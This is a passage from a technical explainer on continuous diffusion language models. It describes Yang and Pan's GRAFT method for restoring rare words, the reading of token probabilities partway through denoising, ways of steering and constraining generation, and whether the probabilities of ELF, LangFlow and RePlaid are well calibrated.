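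GRAFT does not sample words either. It deliberately picks rare ones using a list of word frequencies, so some increase in rare words was to be expected. But the experiment shows that the rare words were still available partway through generation and that both models could build text around them. When Yang and Pan instead sampled a word at every position of the smallest ELF, rare words reached about the human level, but only 14.5% of the texts stayed within the limit on invented words, compared with 69% normally. The words at different positions did not fit together, which can also happen when a masked model fills many blanks at once.

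The repair takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary generation with the smallest ELF. It also lowered MAUVE on all three models where Yang and Pan measured it, including from 0.915 to 0.799 on the largest ELF and from 0.927 to 0.803 on LangFlow. Generative perplexity got worse too, but it penalises rare words by design. Yang and Pan acknowledge that this does not explain the lower MAUVE scores. When scored with GPT-2, the corrected words were about as fitting as rare words in human text, but there was no large blind test with human readers. GRAFT brings word frequencies closer to those of human text, but it may make the text worse overall.

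### Reading a half-finished continuous text

GRAFT's second step shows that users can read token probabilities from ELF before sampling ends, although its normal sampler doesn't compute them that early. To do this, users switch the network to its decoding mode, which takes one extra run. ELF's time runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean text). The outline of a sentence appears at about 0.18, and most later changes are to names. In one text that Yang and Pan followed, a name changed from "Pierre" to "Ryan" to "John".

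The probabilities are useful only during a short window. Before it, they are so spread out that words picked from them don't form coherent text. After about 0.25, the balance of common and rare words hardly changes. Yang and Pan read ELF's probabilities at 0.20, which is 35 to 60% of the way through its steps, depending on the schedule. They read LangFlow's at about step 72 of 256.

ELF's readout is also less closely tied to the model's next step than those of LangFlow and RePlaid. In those two, the softmax produces the average embedding that determines the next state. In ELF, the denoising mode determines the next state, while the readout comes from the decoding mode, which can favour a different word. If a user reads "dog" from ELF partway through generation, the denoising mode may be moving the text towards another word.

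### Steering before the end

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of temperature on RePlaid, logit temperature and score temperature. Logit temperature changes the softmax before the averaging. In the toy example, lowering it to 0.5 moves the average from (0.82, 0.34) to (0.90, 0.25), closer to "cat". Score temperature changes how strongly the average pulls on the noisy vectors, and it was the effective one on arithmetic problems. Lowering either temperature favours the leading candidates, so it would probably worsen any shortage of rare words.

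Models that compute a softmax at every step should also allow tokens to be banned. Banning a token at every step removes it from each average of embeddings and prevents it from being chosen at the end. ELF's normal sampler could apply a ban only at the last step, when the surrounding text already fits the banned word. Plaid's token guidance should also work with RePlaid and LangFlow, because it needs only the gradient of token probabilities.

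Keeping chosen words fixed is harder in a continuous model than in a masked one. ELF accepts given words as an input, and it continued openings of 16 word pieces from human text without trouble. LangFlow has no such input, so Yang and Pan held the opening's vectors in place at every step, but LangFlow then kept repeating the opening. This did not happen with the scattered single words that GRAFT fixes.

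When Yang and Pan pushed selected vectors in ELF slightly towards chosen words over several steps partway through denoising, later steps undid the change. Stronger pushes preserved the words but damaged the text around them. These results show that a continuous state is not automatically easy to steer, but they don't rule out steering as Diffusion-LM did it, with a classifier that recomputed the direction for the whole text at every step.

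### Are the probabilities accurate?

Yang and Pan used ELF's probabilities to rank candidates but did not test whether those probabilities are well calibrated. Hu and colleagues designed the decoding mode for the last step, so good calibration at earlier steps is not guaranteed.

LangFlow's training gives more reason to trust its token probabilities than RePlaid's does. LangFlow uses a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the softmax gives the true probability of each word at each position. At most noise levels, RePlaid's loss depends only on the average embedding, and different probabilities can have the same average. In the toy vocabulary, probabilities of 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.10 for "the" average to (0.82, 0.34). So do 0.41 for "cat", 0.55 for "dog", 0.01 for "the" and 0.03 for "sat". Both sets have the same squared error, even though the second makes "dog" the most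 probable word instead of "cat".

Other parts of RePlaid make such errors less likely, including the cross-entropy loss at the lowest noise level and the exact formula for how close each vector is to each word. A cross-entropy penalty at every noise level would train the probabilities directly, but it made RePlaid's perplexity bound worse.

Researchers could check calibration by adding noise to human text and counting how often each model's predictions are right. This test wouldn't show how accurate the probabilities are during generation, when the vectors drift towards word blends that are rare in training.
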